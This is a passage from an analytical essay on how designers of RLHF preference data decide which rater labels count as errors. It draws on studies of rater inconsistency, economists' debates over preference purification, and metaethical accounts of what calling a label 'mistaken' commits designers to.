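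All 18 cases of generic conversation, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, while no cases about opinions or values were. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence that their categories capture something real. But they used the type of content to help assign the categories, so a strong association was likely from the start. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that nobody can observe what the raters were thinking.

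The researchers are probably right about the rater whose three scores for "Hi there!" spread over the whole scale. Someone might find the greeting too cheerful, or score it against whatever replies they had just read, but neither easily explains so wide a spread. The scores of 89 and then 15 for an accurate answer about geocaching, a treasure-hunting hobby, are a less clear case, because the rater might have wanted a full explanation one day and a short one the next.

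The test also detects non-attitudes only when they produce inconsistent ratings. A rater who gave every greeting 50 would look consistent, but might care no more about greetings than the rater who gave 10, 50 and 100.

### Who decides that two questions are the same?

In PluriHarms, raters saw each request only once, so the team compared raters' scores within seven pairs of similar requests. One researcher judged that the two requests meant the same thing in three pairs and that one was more harmful in the other four. If a rater's scores for two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points, the team took this as a sign of a constructed preference. If a rater scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher, the team suspected a non-attitude.

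Scores for the equivalent pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent one.

Another pair the team called "equivalent" is more debatable. Both requests ask how to find weaknesses in software by taking it apart. One specifies that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other says the user is studying security testing and asks for detailed steps. Yet for a pair of questions about self-injury, the team decided that a stated wish to avoid the risks made one question less harmful. A rater who applied that principle to the software pair could reasonably score the two requests differently and would then count as inconsistent. Still, the average scores for the software requests were nearly the same, 48 and 49, so raters as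 a group did not consider either one worse.

For the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65. The gap could be a framing effect, in which alarming words raise the score without changing the request, or people could have understood the two requests differently. The researchers accept that someone could treat any change of wording as meaningful and that independent checks of their pairs would help.

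### Removing the inconsistent raters

The paper's most striking claim is that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result doesn't depend on the paired requests. It comes from a different measure, which divides the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected if the same rater's scores were grouped at random:

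inconsistency = variance within the theme / expected variance in a random group

A ratio well below 1 is supposed to indicate stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 weak or absent ones. But some requests within a theme may be much worse than others. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every request about animals and 20 to every request about privacy. The variance within each theme is zero, so this rater looks perfectly consistent. Another rater gives 10 to the mild half of each theme and 90 to the severe half. The variance is 1,600 both within each theme and in a random group, so the ratio is 1, and this rater appears to have weak or absent preferences despite carefully distinguishing mild requests from severe ones.

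The raters in the real data are unlikely to be this extreme, and their average ratio was significantly below 1. Still, a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a rater contradicts themselves.

The team's detailed analysis splits raters at the median, so the developer would remove half of them as "highly inconsistent", which is more than the phrase suggests. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. If both halves rated equally often, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by 6 to 7 points.

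To see how this affects small samples, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. It would be useful to compare these counts with how many verdicts change when a developer removes a random half of the raters, since verdicts on prompts near the cutoff can change whenever the sample does.

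The difference in severity matters to a developer even if its cause is unclear, because removing the less consistent half of the raters would produce a system that treats more requests as harmful. That could be an improvement if those raters were careless, but if they were distinguishing mild requests from severe ones, the developer would be discarding the more discerning judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters this way produces better reward models.

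### Consistently wrong, or right the second time

Both kinds of check have trouble catching the mistake of the rater in the earlier example, who thinks stiff necks come only from bad posture. A month later the rater would still call the meningitis warning scaremongering, and would give the same answer to a reworded question. Comparing the rater's own judgments won't expose the mistake unless something changes the rater's mind in the meantime.

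Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is not enough, since a rater might always take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant something else. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) raises a similar concern about a language model that scored sections of 50 research papers. The model repeated its own judgments more reliably than human raters repeated theirs, but it could have been repeating the same bias each time.

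Researchers may nevertheless treat a steady pattern as worth learning. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) looks for stable differences among four raters who labeled the sentence pairs. One used "neither" most often and "true" least, while another used "false" most. Such a habit could equally reflect a considered view about when one sentence follows from another or the same misreading of the instructions repeated 500 times.

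Checking raters against their own judgments can penalize them for learning. Suppose someone chooses the short headache reply on Monday, reads about meningitis on Wednesday, and chooses the hedged reply on Friday. A consistency check treats the change as unreliability and may reduce the influence of both labels, including the better-informed one. Self-review keeps the later judgment but marks the first label as an error, although it accurately reported what the rater thought on Monday.

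Self-review favors the later judgment whatever caused the change, which works well if people mostly change their minds for good reasons. But, as with Christiano's table of behavior, a developer can't tell from the judgments alone which changes are corrections. To identify them, the developer has to appeal to idealized approval. Economists do something similar, and controversial, when they try to "purify" people's preferences of mistakes.

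In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied raters who may have been learning. They asked 25 people to identify persuasion and manipulation techniques in dialogues aimed at adolescents. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. On average, raters kept only 65% of their original technique labels. They kept "flattery" about three quarters of the time but "liking" only 41%, and they often replaced "liking" with a more specific label.

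Raters' agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a strict consistency test would have rejected much of their work. Yet language models did slightly better with the later labels. For a model shown 30 examples, the overlap between its answers and the test labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536. Markiewicz and colleagues point out that perfect agreement with earlier labels would have ruled out any gain in the raters' competence.

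The improvement is modest evidence that the later labels were more accurate. The same raters produced the test labels between the two rounds, after finishing the first 30 dialogues. The later labels may have matched the test labels better partly because the raters had settled into shared habits. Experts also agreed with their own earlier labels more than non-experts did (0.51 against 0.39), so consistency had some relation to skill, though it can't fully measure it.

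### Tired, distressed or calm

A rater's answers might also change with how they feel. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that sustained stress could lead raters to favor replies that offer comfort immediately and practical advice later. The paper proposes ways to look for this effect but contains no data from raters.

They show why collecting more labels might not remove such a bias. Suppose raters in a normal state split evenly between a comforting reply and a practical one. If strained raters produce 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose comfort, the overall share for comfort becomes

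0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

More labels of the same kind will make the estimate of 53% more precise but won't bring it back to 50%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels scores the comforting reply about 0.12 higher, and further training can magnify this small gap. If the penalty for departing from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, the ideal trained chatbot's odds of giving the comforting reply rise by a factor of exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

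Shared working conditions would also make the data less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1. They would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, according to a standard formula from survey statistics. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from people comparing chatbot replies.

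The proposed audit would check whether raters' preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing material. The planned pilot study would examine only the replies of publicly available models, so it could detect the predicted style of reply but could not establish that stressed raters caused it.

The calculation counts a label as distorted if it differs from what the rater would have chosen in the unshifted state. This is reasonable for exhaustion, since a person too tired to read a reply is a poor judge of it, but distress is less straightforward. A rater who has just read several messages from frightened patients may choose the short headache reply because it is comforting. A calm rater may notice the missing warning but underestimate how much a frightened person needs reassurance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise this issue when they ask whose preferences, "in what state",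 should define alignment. Their audit could detect whether raters' preferences drift, but it could not determine which state to trust.

### Would a richer noise model be enough?

A defender of standard methods could accept all these findings and add terms to the noise model for individual raters, the difficulty of each item, or the effect of its wording. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such extensions could in principle fit any pattern of inconsistency. They also accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A that is worth learning.

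They object that the four types of response need different treatment. A developer should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, fix the task where raters misread it, and train on genuine preferences. A model that treats all four as different amounts of noise would lose these distinctions. They add that inconsistency in PluriHarms is associated with more lenient harm scores, whereas errors under a standard noise model scatter evenly around the true value.

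The first part of this reply is persuasive against a model with a single noise setting, but less so against richer ones. A statistician could include a separate category for people who answer at random, though finding out who belongs in it is harder. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their comparisons after three days favored the same reply 68% of the time. This would happen if every rater had a steady leaning and followed it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), but also if raters had completely firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and tossed a coin in the rest.

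Asking raters a third time would not help, because both accounts predict that they will give the same answer all three times in 52% of comparisons. The predictions differ for giving the same answer all four times, at 41% and 44% of comparisons, but a developer would need many raters willing to answer four times to detect the difference.

Better data could settle that question, but not how to treat a wording effect once someone has measured it. Even if a richer model estimated that one description of the reactor request raises harm scores by 15 points, the developer would still have to decide whether the right score is 80, 65 or something in between. Asking the raters again wouldn't resolve this, because their answer would also depend on how the question is worded.

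## Does calling a label an error commit designers to a standard beyond approval?

Whichever harm score a developer settles on for the reactor request, some raters' scores will count as mistakes. A short argument seems to show that this alone takes the developer beyond what people approve:

1. A labeling error is a label that fails to match some standard.
2. If the standard were recorded approval, every label would match it.
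3. So anyone who counts some labels as errors is using a different standard.

The argument works, except in odd cases such as a software fault that changes a label after the rater gives it. But it proves only that the standard for a label can't be that same label, and the standard can still consist of other approvals. When a developer takes a majority vote on the headache replies, the standard is made entirely of the ten labels, and the three for B, the hedged reply, don't match it. When a rater withdraws a label, the standard is that rater's later approval. Idealized approval is further from the data but is still a kind of approval.

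An accountant can likewise tell from two conflicting entries that a ledger contains an error, but needs something besides the two entries to find out which one is wrong.

### Which approvals should count?

Suppose the ten headache raters read a short explanation of why a fever with a stiff neck is dangerous, and four of the seven who chose A switch to B. The vote changes from 7–3 for A to 7–3 for B. The original ten labels contain three errors if the first majority sets the standard, seven if the second majority does, and four if the standard is each rater's own second answer.

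All three standards consist of approvals. The developer could ask the raters which one to use, but their answers would be further approvals and might also conflict. Perhaps six of the ten would favor the second vote if asked after the explanation, but only four if asked before it. The developer would then have to decide which set of answers to follow.

This suggests a stronger argument:

1. People's approvals conflict between people, times and circumstances.
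2. Approvals can't settle which of them takes priority, because any approval used to settle it may conflict with another.
3. So a developer who identifies errors where approvals conflict must at some point rely on a rule that approvals did not supply.

The second step fails when raters are consistent about which of their judgments to trust. A rater who clicked the wrong button will reject the label no matter when or how they are asked, so a developer can discard it without relying on a contestable rule. The argument applies to harder cases, in which raters' views about which judgments to trust vary as well as the judgments themselves.

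People can also rely on a rule without believing it is correct. A committee may adopt majority voting only because it has to reach a decision. And people who do believe their rule is correct may have no theory of what makes it correct. Designers who mark labels as errors need some standard, but the argument doesn't show that they must take a side in metaethics.

### Correcting people's choices in economics

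Economists have had a similar dispute. They traditionally measure people's welfare by how far their preferences are satisfied, which is a problem if people's choices depend on irrelevant details. Many behavioral economists respond with "preference purification". They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, work out what each person would have chosen without them, and measure welfare by those corrected preferences.

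Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that there may be no underlying preference to recover. In an experiment they describe, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. Both groups could leave with the mug or with money, so the difference seems irrational. But the results don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, just as the reactor scores don't show which wording misled people.

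Advocates of purification would look for the value that students would give with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues test this idea with Joe, an imaginary cafeteria customer who picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information there is, including exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.

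These facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner still feels Joe's pull toward whatever is at the front of the counter, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. Removing every error can therefore leave the inconsistency in place. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" whose consistent preferences are distorted by a psychological shell, and that this assumption has no support in psychology.

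A mathematical correction has the same difficulty, as the Allais paradox shows. In one version, people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination. If u is the value of a prize in millions of dollars and u(0) = 0, the first choice implies

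u(0.5) > 0.10u(2.5) + 0.89u(0.5), or 0.11u(0.5) > 0.10u(2.5)

The second choice implies the opposite.

One proposal for purification uses the example of a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about medical gambles. The doctor fits a model in which the patient distorts probabilities, then replaces the distorted probabilities with the true ones to calculate what the patient would have wanted. Infante and colleagues ask what mistake the patient is supposed to have made. People who face the Allais gambles have just read the probabilities and could repeat them if asked. They choose *as if* they had false beliefs about the probabilities, but it doesn't follow that they have any. Similarly, a model that assumes carelessness may fit a rater's labels best even if the rater was careful.

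Leonard Savage, who helped found expected utility theory, made the inconsistent choices himself when he first saw the gambles. He then redescribed them as draws from 100 lottery tickets, changed his second choice, and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to his change of mind, but they see no proof that it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. He had consulted his feelings about a third choice and trusted them more than his feelings about the first two. A rater who revises a label after seeing the question presented differently is in much the same position.

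### Two defenses of purification

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification in some cases, replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to conclude that health matters more to Joe than sweets do, and that choosing cake is a mistake by Joe's own standards.

In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues imagine Joe in two places. In front of the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. In the cafeteria, if he had brought too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. His regret therefore supports fruit in one place and cake in the other. One defender of purification suggested asking Joe which situation best represents his true self, but Joe's answer may also depend on where he is when asked. A developer who asks raters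 which of their votes should count faces the same regress.

A better defense of purification makes no claim about how people reason. Philosophers such as John Broome distinguish reasoning well from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. A defender can define Joe's purified preferences as those he would have after the smallest change that makes his attitudes coherent. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes that the choice is up to him, yet intends to choose cake. Replacing his intention to choose cake with an intention to choose fruit makes him coherent, and the defender doesn't have to assume that a more rational Joe exists inside him.

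But Joe would also become coherent if he gave up the intention to stay healthy, which is just as small a change. The defender can choose between these changes by appealing to something most people accept, such as that health is generally good for a person. That seems sensible, but this reason for keeping one intention and dropping the other doesn't come from Joe's own attitudes. The appeal works because the defender treats coherent preferences as *evidence* of what is good for Joe, which other evidence can supplement. This defense avoids the inner agent by accepting a standard partly independent of what Joe approves.

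*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* also argues that purification may not work as a general way to infer true preferences from incoherent ones. According to the paper, purification has to assume that the preferences relevant to welfare don't vary with context, which is hard to justify for people whose behavior does vary.

### What carries over to raters

Much of the critics' case applies to raters, whose judgments vary with wording and circumstances. Designers whose noise models appeal to what a rater would choose on reflection seldom explain what good reflection consists of. Even full information may not settle how much extra reading a warning is worth.

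Ghafouri and colleagues come close to purification in their account of genuine preferences. They say a genuine preference tends to stay stable over time, survive rewording, predict what the person does and fit the person's related attitudes. SuperReasoner could fail the rewording test without making an error. Ghafouri and colleagues partly allow for this by treating constructed preferences as weak evidence rather than as worthless.

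Economists who purify preferences want to make people better off as those people themselves judge it, so they need to know what each person would choose without mistakes. That premise doesn't carry over to the headache raters, who are judging replies meant for somebody else. Designers can call a label favoring reply A a mistake because the reply would harm patients, without a theory of what the rater would prefer on reflection.

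Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as a household buying energy on an expensive tariff when a competitor offers exactly the same product for less. The competitor's tariff is cheaper whatever the household thinks of it. Whether a reply leaves out a symptom that needs urgent care is a similar question, but how much reassurance a frightened patient should get is closer to the choice between cake and fruit.

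### Four things designers could mean by "mistake"

Suppose the designers say that the seven labels for A are mistakes. Philosophers have at least four accounts of what they might be doing.

| Reading | What the designers are doing | What should make them reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalist | Noting that the labels depart from a useful model | A more useful model |
| Subjectivist | Claiming that certain people would not approve of A under better conditions | Evidence that those people still would |
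| Expressivist | Voicing their own rejection of A | Anything about the replies that changes their attitude |
| Realist | Claiming that B is better whatever anyone approves | Evidence that A is better |

The labels and the trained chatbot could be the same in all four cases, but the answer to whether the designers have committed to a standard beyond approval differs with each reading.

### Errors as a modeling convenience

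An instrumentalist says a noise model is a device for predicting labels. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, neither the rain nor the forecast is mistaken. Similarly, a developer who predicts that 30% of raters will choose B need not call those raters wrong. On this view, "error" is only a name for the gap between a label and the score the model assigns.

Infante and colleagues describe a respectable version of this approach, which they call regularization. An economist modeling where unemployment occurs may assign every job seeker one home, even though some have two and others have none. The economist chooses a location for these people more or less arbitrarily, without supposing that they have a true home they don't know about. *Reply to Hausman* (2023), a short paper in the debate over what economists mean by preference, agrees that idealized assumptions about preferences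 can be justified for a particular explanatory or predictive task.

Predicting labels doesn't settle what the chatbot should do, as with the economists' reading of the Boltzmann rule. An instrumentalist has to add a goal, such as keeping subscribers, and can admit that it is only the company's goal.

That position is consistent, and some developers may work this way. But they can't also tell the three people who chose B that the chatbot gives them what they really wanted. Similarly, Infante and colleagues' objections apply to economists who claim to be correcting errors or helping people choose better, but not to those who only regularize people's choices.

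*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) raises a related problem for a system built on error theory, the view that moral claims aim to describe facts but that no such facts exist. Such a system might treat morality as a useful fiction and minimize some index of harm. If the index were a poor guide in a complex case, the system might have no principled way to recognize that anything had gone wrong.

### What people would approve under better conditions

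*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* uses "preferentist" for approaches that treat preferences as basic. Subjectivists about value also start from people's attitudes, but the more careful ones don't treat every attitude as authoritative.

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all the nonmoral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. The theory defines rightness by a response, though Firth didn't call it subjectivist, since no such observer has to exist. In 1989 David Lewis proposed that something is valuable if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, that is, with the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. By valuing something, Lewis meant desiring to desire it.

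Both accounts allow for labeling errors while keeping approval as the standard. A rater who chose A because of a false belief about stiff necks would not approve of that choice if fully informed. A unanimous vote can be wrong for the same reason.

The philosopher David Enoch has pressed subjectivists, who think that people's responses determine value, on why the ideal conditions should matter. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* points out that they rarely let all actual responses count. Normally, responses made in good conditions are preferable because they are more accurate. A thermometer in the shade, for example, is a better guide to the air temperature than one in direct sun. But if approval is what makes a reply good, better-placed raters have no independent fact to be more accurate about.

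Subjectivists can answer that information helps people respond to the option in front of them. The rater who thinks the meningitis warning is scaremongering has, in effect, rejected a different reply, one with a needless warning. Learning the facts lets this rater judge the real one. This is a good reason to count informed approval, but it doesn't easily justify the other ideal conditions, such as calm. A calm rater and a frightened one may both know exactly what A and B contain and still disagree about how much comfort a patient needs.

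### Can dispositions define a mistake?

Idealized approval is a disposition, a fact about how someone *would* respond. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that such facts can't by themselves explain what makes a response mistaken. Kripke was writing about meaning, but his argument also casts doubt on attempts to define label errors in terms of idealized approval.

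Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke asks what makes it true that by "plus" they mean addition. They might instead mean "quus", which matches addition if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. An obvious answer is that they are disposed to say that 68 plus 57 is 125.

Kripke replies that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will give wrong answers to many sums. If their dispositions determine which function they mean, they must mean some unusual function and be computing it correctly, so their answers would not be mistakes.

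Defining the correct label as the one people would give in ideal conditions is circular if "ideal" means conditions in which they give the right answer. Defining it as the label they would give after other people correct them is also circular if only accurate corrections count, and if any correction counts, suggestible people will exchange right answers for wrong ones. The same problem arises with a rater who switches to B after reading about meningitis and back to A after reading a complaint about timid chatbots.

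A dispositionalist can reply that Firth and Lewis describe their conditions without mentioning the right answer, so their definitions aren't circular. But this reply doesn't explain why those conditions matter, which is Enoch's question.

The other reply is that people have dispositions about the steps of a task as well as the result. Someone who adds 68 and 57 but forgets to carry may still agree that 8 plus 7 is 15 and that the 1 belongs in the next column. Their answer then conflicts with what they accept at each step. Similarly, if a rater marks A after skimming both replies, but agrees that B warns of a real emergency and that such a warning matters more than brevity, the label is a mistake by the rater's own dispositions.

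This account works well for slips, but it assumes that judgments about the steps outrank judgments about the result. People sometimes reasonably do the opposite, giving up a principle when they see where it leads in a particular case. After comparing the headache replies, for example, a rater could decide that brevity mattered more than they had thought. Dispositions can reveal that the two judgments conflict, but designers need a further rule to determine which one is mistaken.

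### Calling a label mistaken as voicing an attitude

Expressivists hold that moral judgments are more like desires than descriptions of the world. On this view, a designer who calls a label favoring A mistaken is expressing opposition to A, not reporting that they or anyone else opposes it.

Expressivism differs from the view that approval makes things right. If the designer and all ten raters came to prefer A, someone who thinks "better" means "what we approve of" would have to say that A had become the better reply. An expressivist could deny this, because their answer expresses their current attitude toward giving patients A in that imagined situation, where patients would still miss the warning.

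*Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley, 2018) gives a general version of this point. "Torture is wrong regardless of what we think of it" can express disapproval of torture in all circumstances, including those in which we like it. Saying that it is *true* that torture is wrong expresses the same disapproval. Quasi-realism is the philosopher Simon Blackburn's name for the attempt to justify talk of moral truth and error without assuming that moral judgments describe an independent moral reality.

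An expressivist designer can therefore say that B would be the correct label even if every rater, fully informed, approved of A. This claim goes beyond the raters' approval in every sense but doesn't require belief in a realm of moral facts.

### Could the designers' own settled view be wrong?

Expressivists must also explain what it means for designers to doubt themselves. If "B is better" describes nothing, it isn't obvious what "B is better, but I might be mistaken" means. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn answers that people admire qualities such as being informed, sensitive, mature, imaginative and coherent, and know that they may lack them. To think that I might be mistaken is to think that I might give up my view if I improved in these respects. For example, a designer might worry that they would stop preferring B if they knew how rarely frightened patients finish a long reply.

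Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), argued that Blackburn's account of error works for ordinary doubts but fails for fundamental ones. Call a judgment stable if it would survive every change that its holder would regard as an improvement. Other people's stable judgments can be wrong. For example, a perfectly coherent Caligula might approve of torture and reject every change that would lead him to stop. But if my own judgment is stable, no change that I would regard as an improvement would overturn it, so by Blackburn's account it isn't mistaken. Quasi-realists would then have a guarantee that their own stable judgments aren't mistaken, but wouldn't extend it to anyone else's, which seems smug.

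According to Bex-Priestley, Blackburn replied that Egan had confused changes I would *recognize* as improvements with changes that *are* improvements. My judgment might survive every change of the first kind and still be false. Sebastian Köhler objected that Blackburn hadn't said what attitude someone expresses by saying "my stable judgment might be mistaken". When expressivists call a change an improvement, they voice their own approval of it, so from their point of view the two kinds of change seem to be the same.

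Michael Ridge answered that a person can consistently believe that a judgment *will* survive improvement while accepting that it *might* not. Only someone certain that their judgment was stable would have to rule out being wrong, and anyone that certain is smug whatever their metaethics.

Bex-Priestley thinks part of the problem remains. One of my judgments might be stable without my knowing it. An expressivist can't coherently think that such a judgment might also be false, and so has to accept that "if my judgment is stable, it is true", which a realist can reject. Bex-Priestley considers this a minor drawback, because people don't know which of their judgments are stable and can go on doubting all of them.

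Other philosophers have tried to reduce the problem further. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, argues that "I might be mistaken" expresses moral uncertainty, which expressivists then have to explain in their own terms. Gamester (2021) suggests that when reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, there may be no determinate answer about which is correct. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) examines what is wrong with being smug and argues that this makes Egan's worry manageable.

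The dispute has a limited practical effect on a team that writes gold labels. The team can think that a rival's preference for A is wrong and beyond correction. If Bex-Priestley is right, an expressivist on the team can't coherently think the same about their own preference for B. But the team doesn't know whether hearing from doctors and patients would change that preference, so it has as much reason as before to ask them.

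### Raters as evidence of independent facts

Realists hold that one reply can be better than another regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, raters provide evidence of which reply is better, which is one of the roles Coyne describes. Realism gives the simplest explanation of how a unanimous panel can be wrong. It answers Enoch's question directly, because informed and careful judgments deserve more weight if they are more likely to be accurate. Realism also explains why designers should take dissent seriously, since a dissenting rater may have noticed something the designers missed.

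It is hard to tell whether raters are good at detecting such facts. If 101 raters judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time. Developers can't tell these two cases apart from the labels alone. They can check judgments about symptoms against medical records, but no comparable record shows how much comfort a patient ought to receive.

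A realist can start from moral judgments that seem beyond serious doubt and check which raters get those right. This is reasonable, though it assumes that the same raters are also reliable on harder questions. *Meta-ethics and AI* points out that biases such as framing effects are a problem for both realists and anti-realists. A system built on realist assumptions may record a bias as a moral fact, while one built on anti-realist assumptions may preserve it as one of people's attitudes.

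Bex-Priestley thinks expressivists have an advantage here. A realist has to explain why we have access to the moral facts and the coherent Caligula doesn't. An expressivist can't coherently think they have no way of knowing the moral truth, so this radical doubt doesn't arise for them in the same way. A realist may reply that being unable to doubt something doesn't make it true.

The two sides may be closer than they look. Reductive realists identify facts about what is good or right with facts of another kind, such as those about well-being. Streumer (2025) argues in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that they can answer the charge of relativism in the same way quasi-realists do, and that the remaining difference between their view and expressivism is unimportant. If so, two designers could write identical gold labels while disagreeing about which of these theories is true, and agreeing on the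 theory might not settle how long the headache warning should be.
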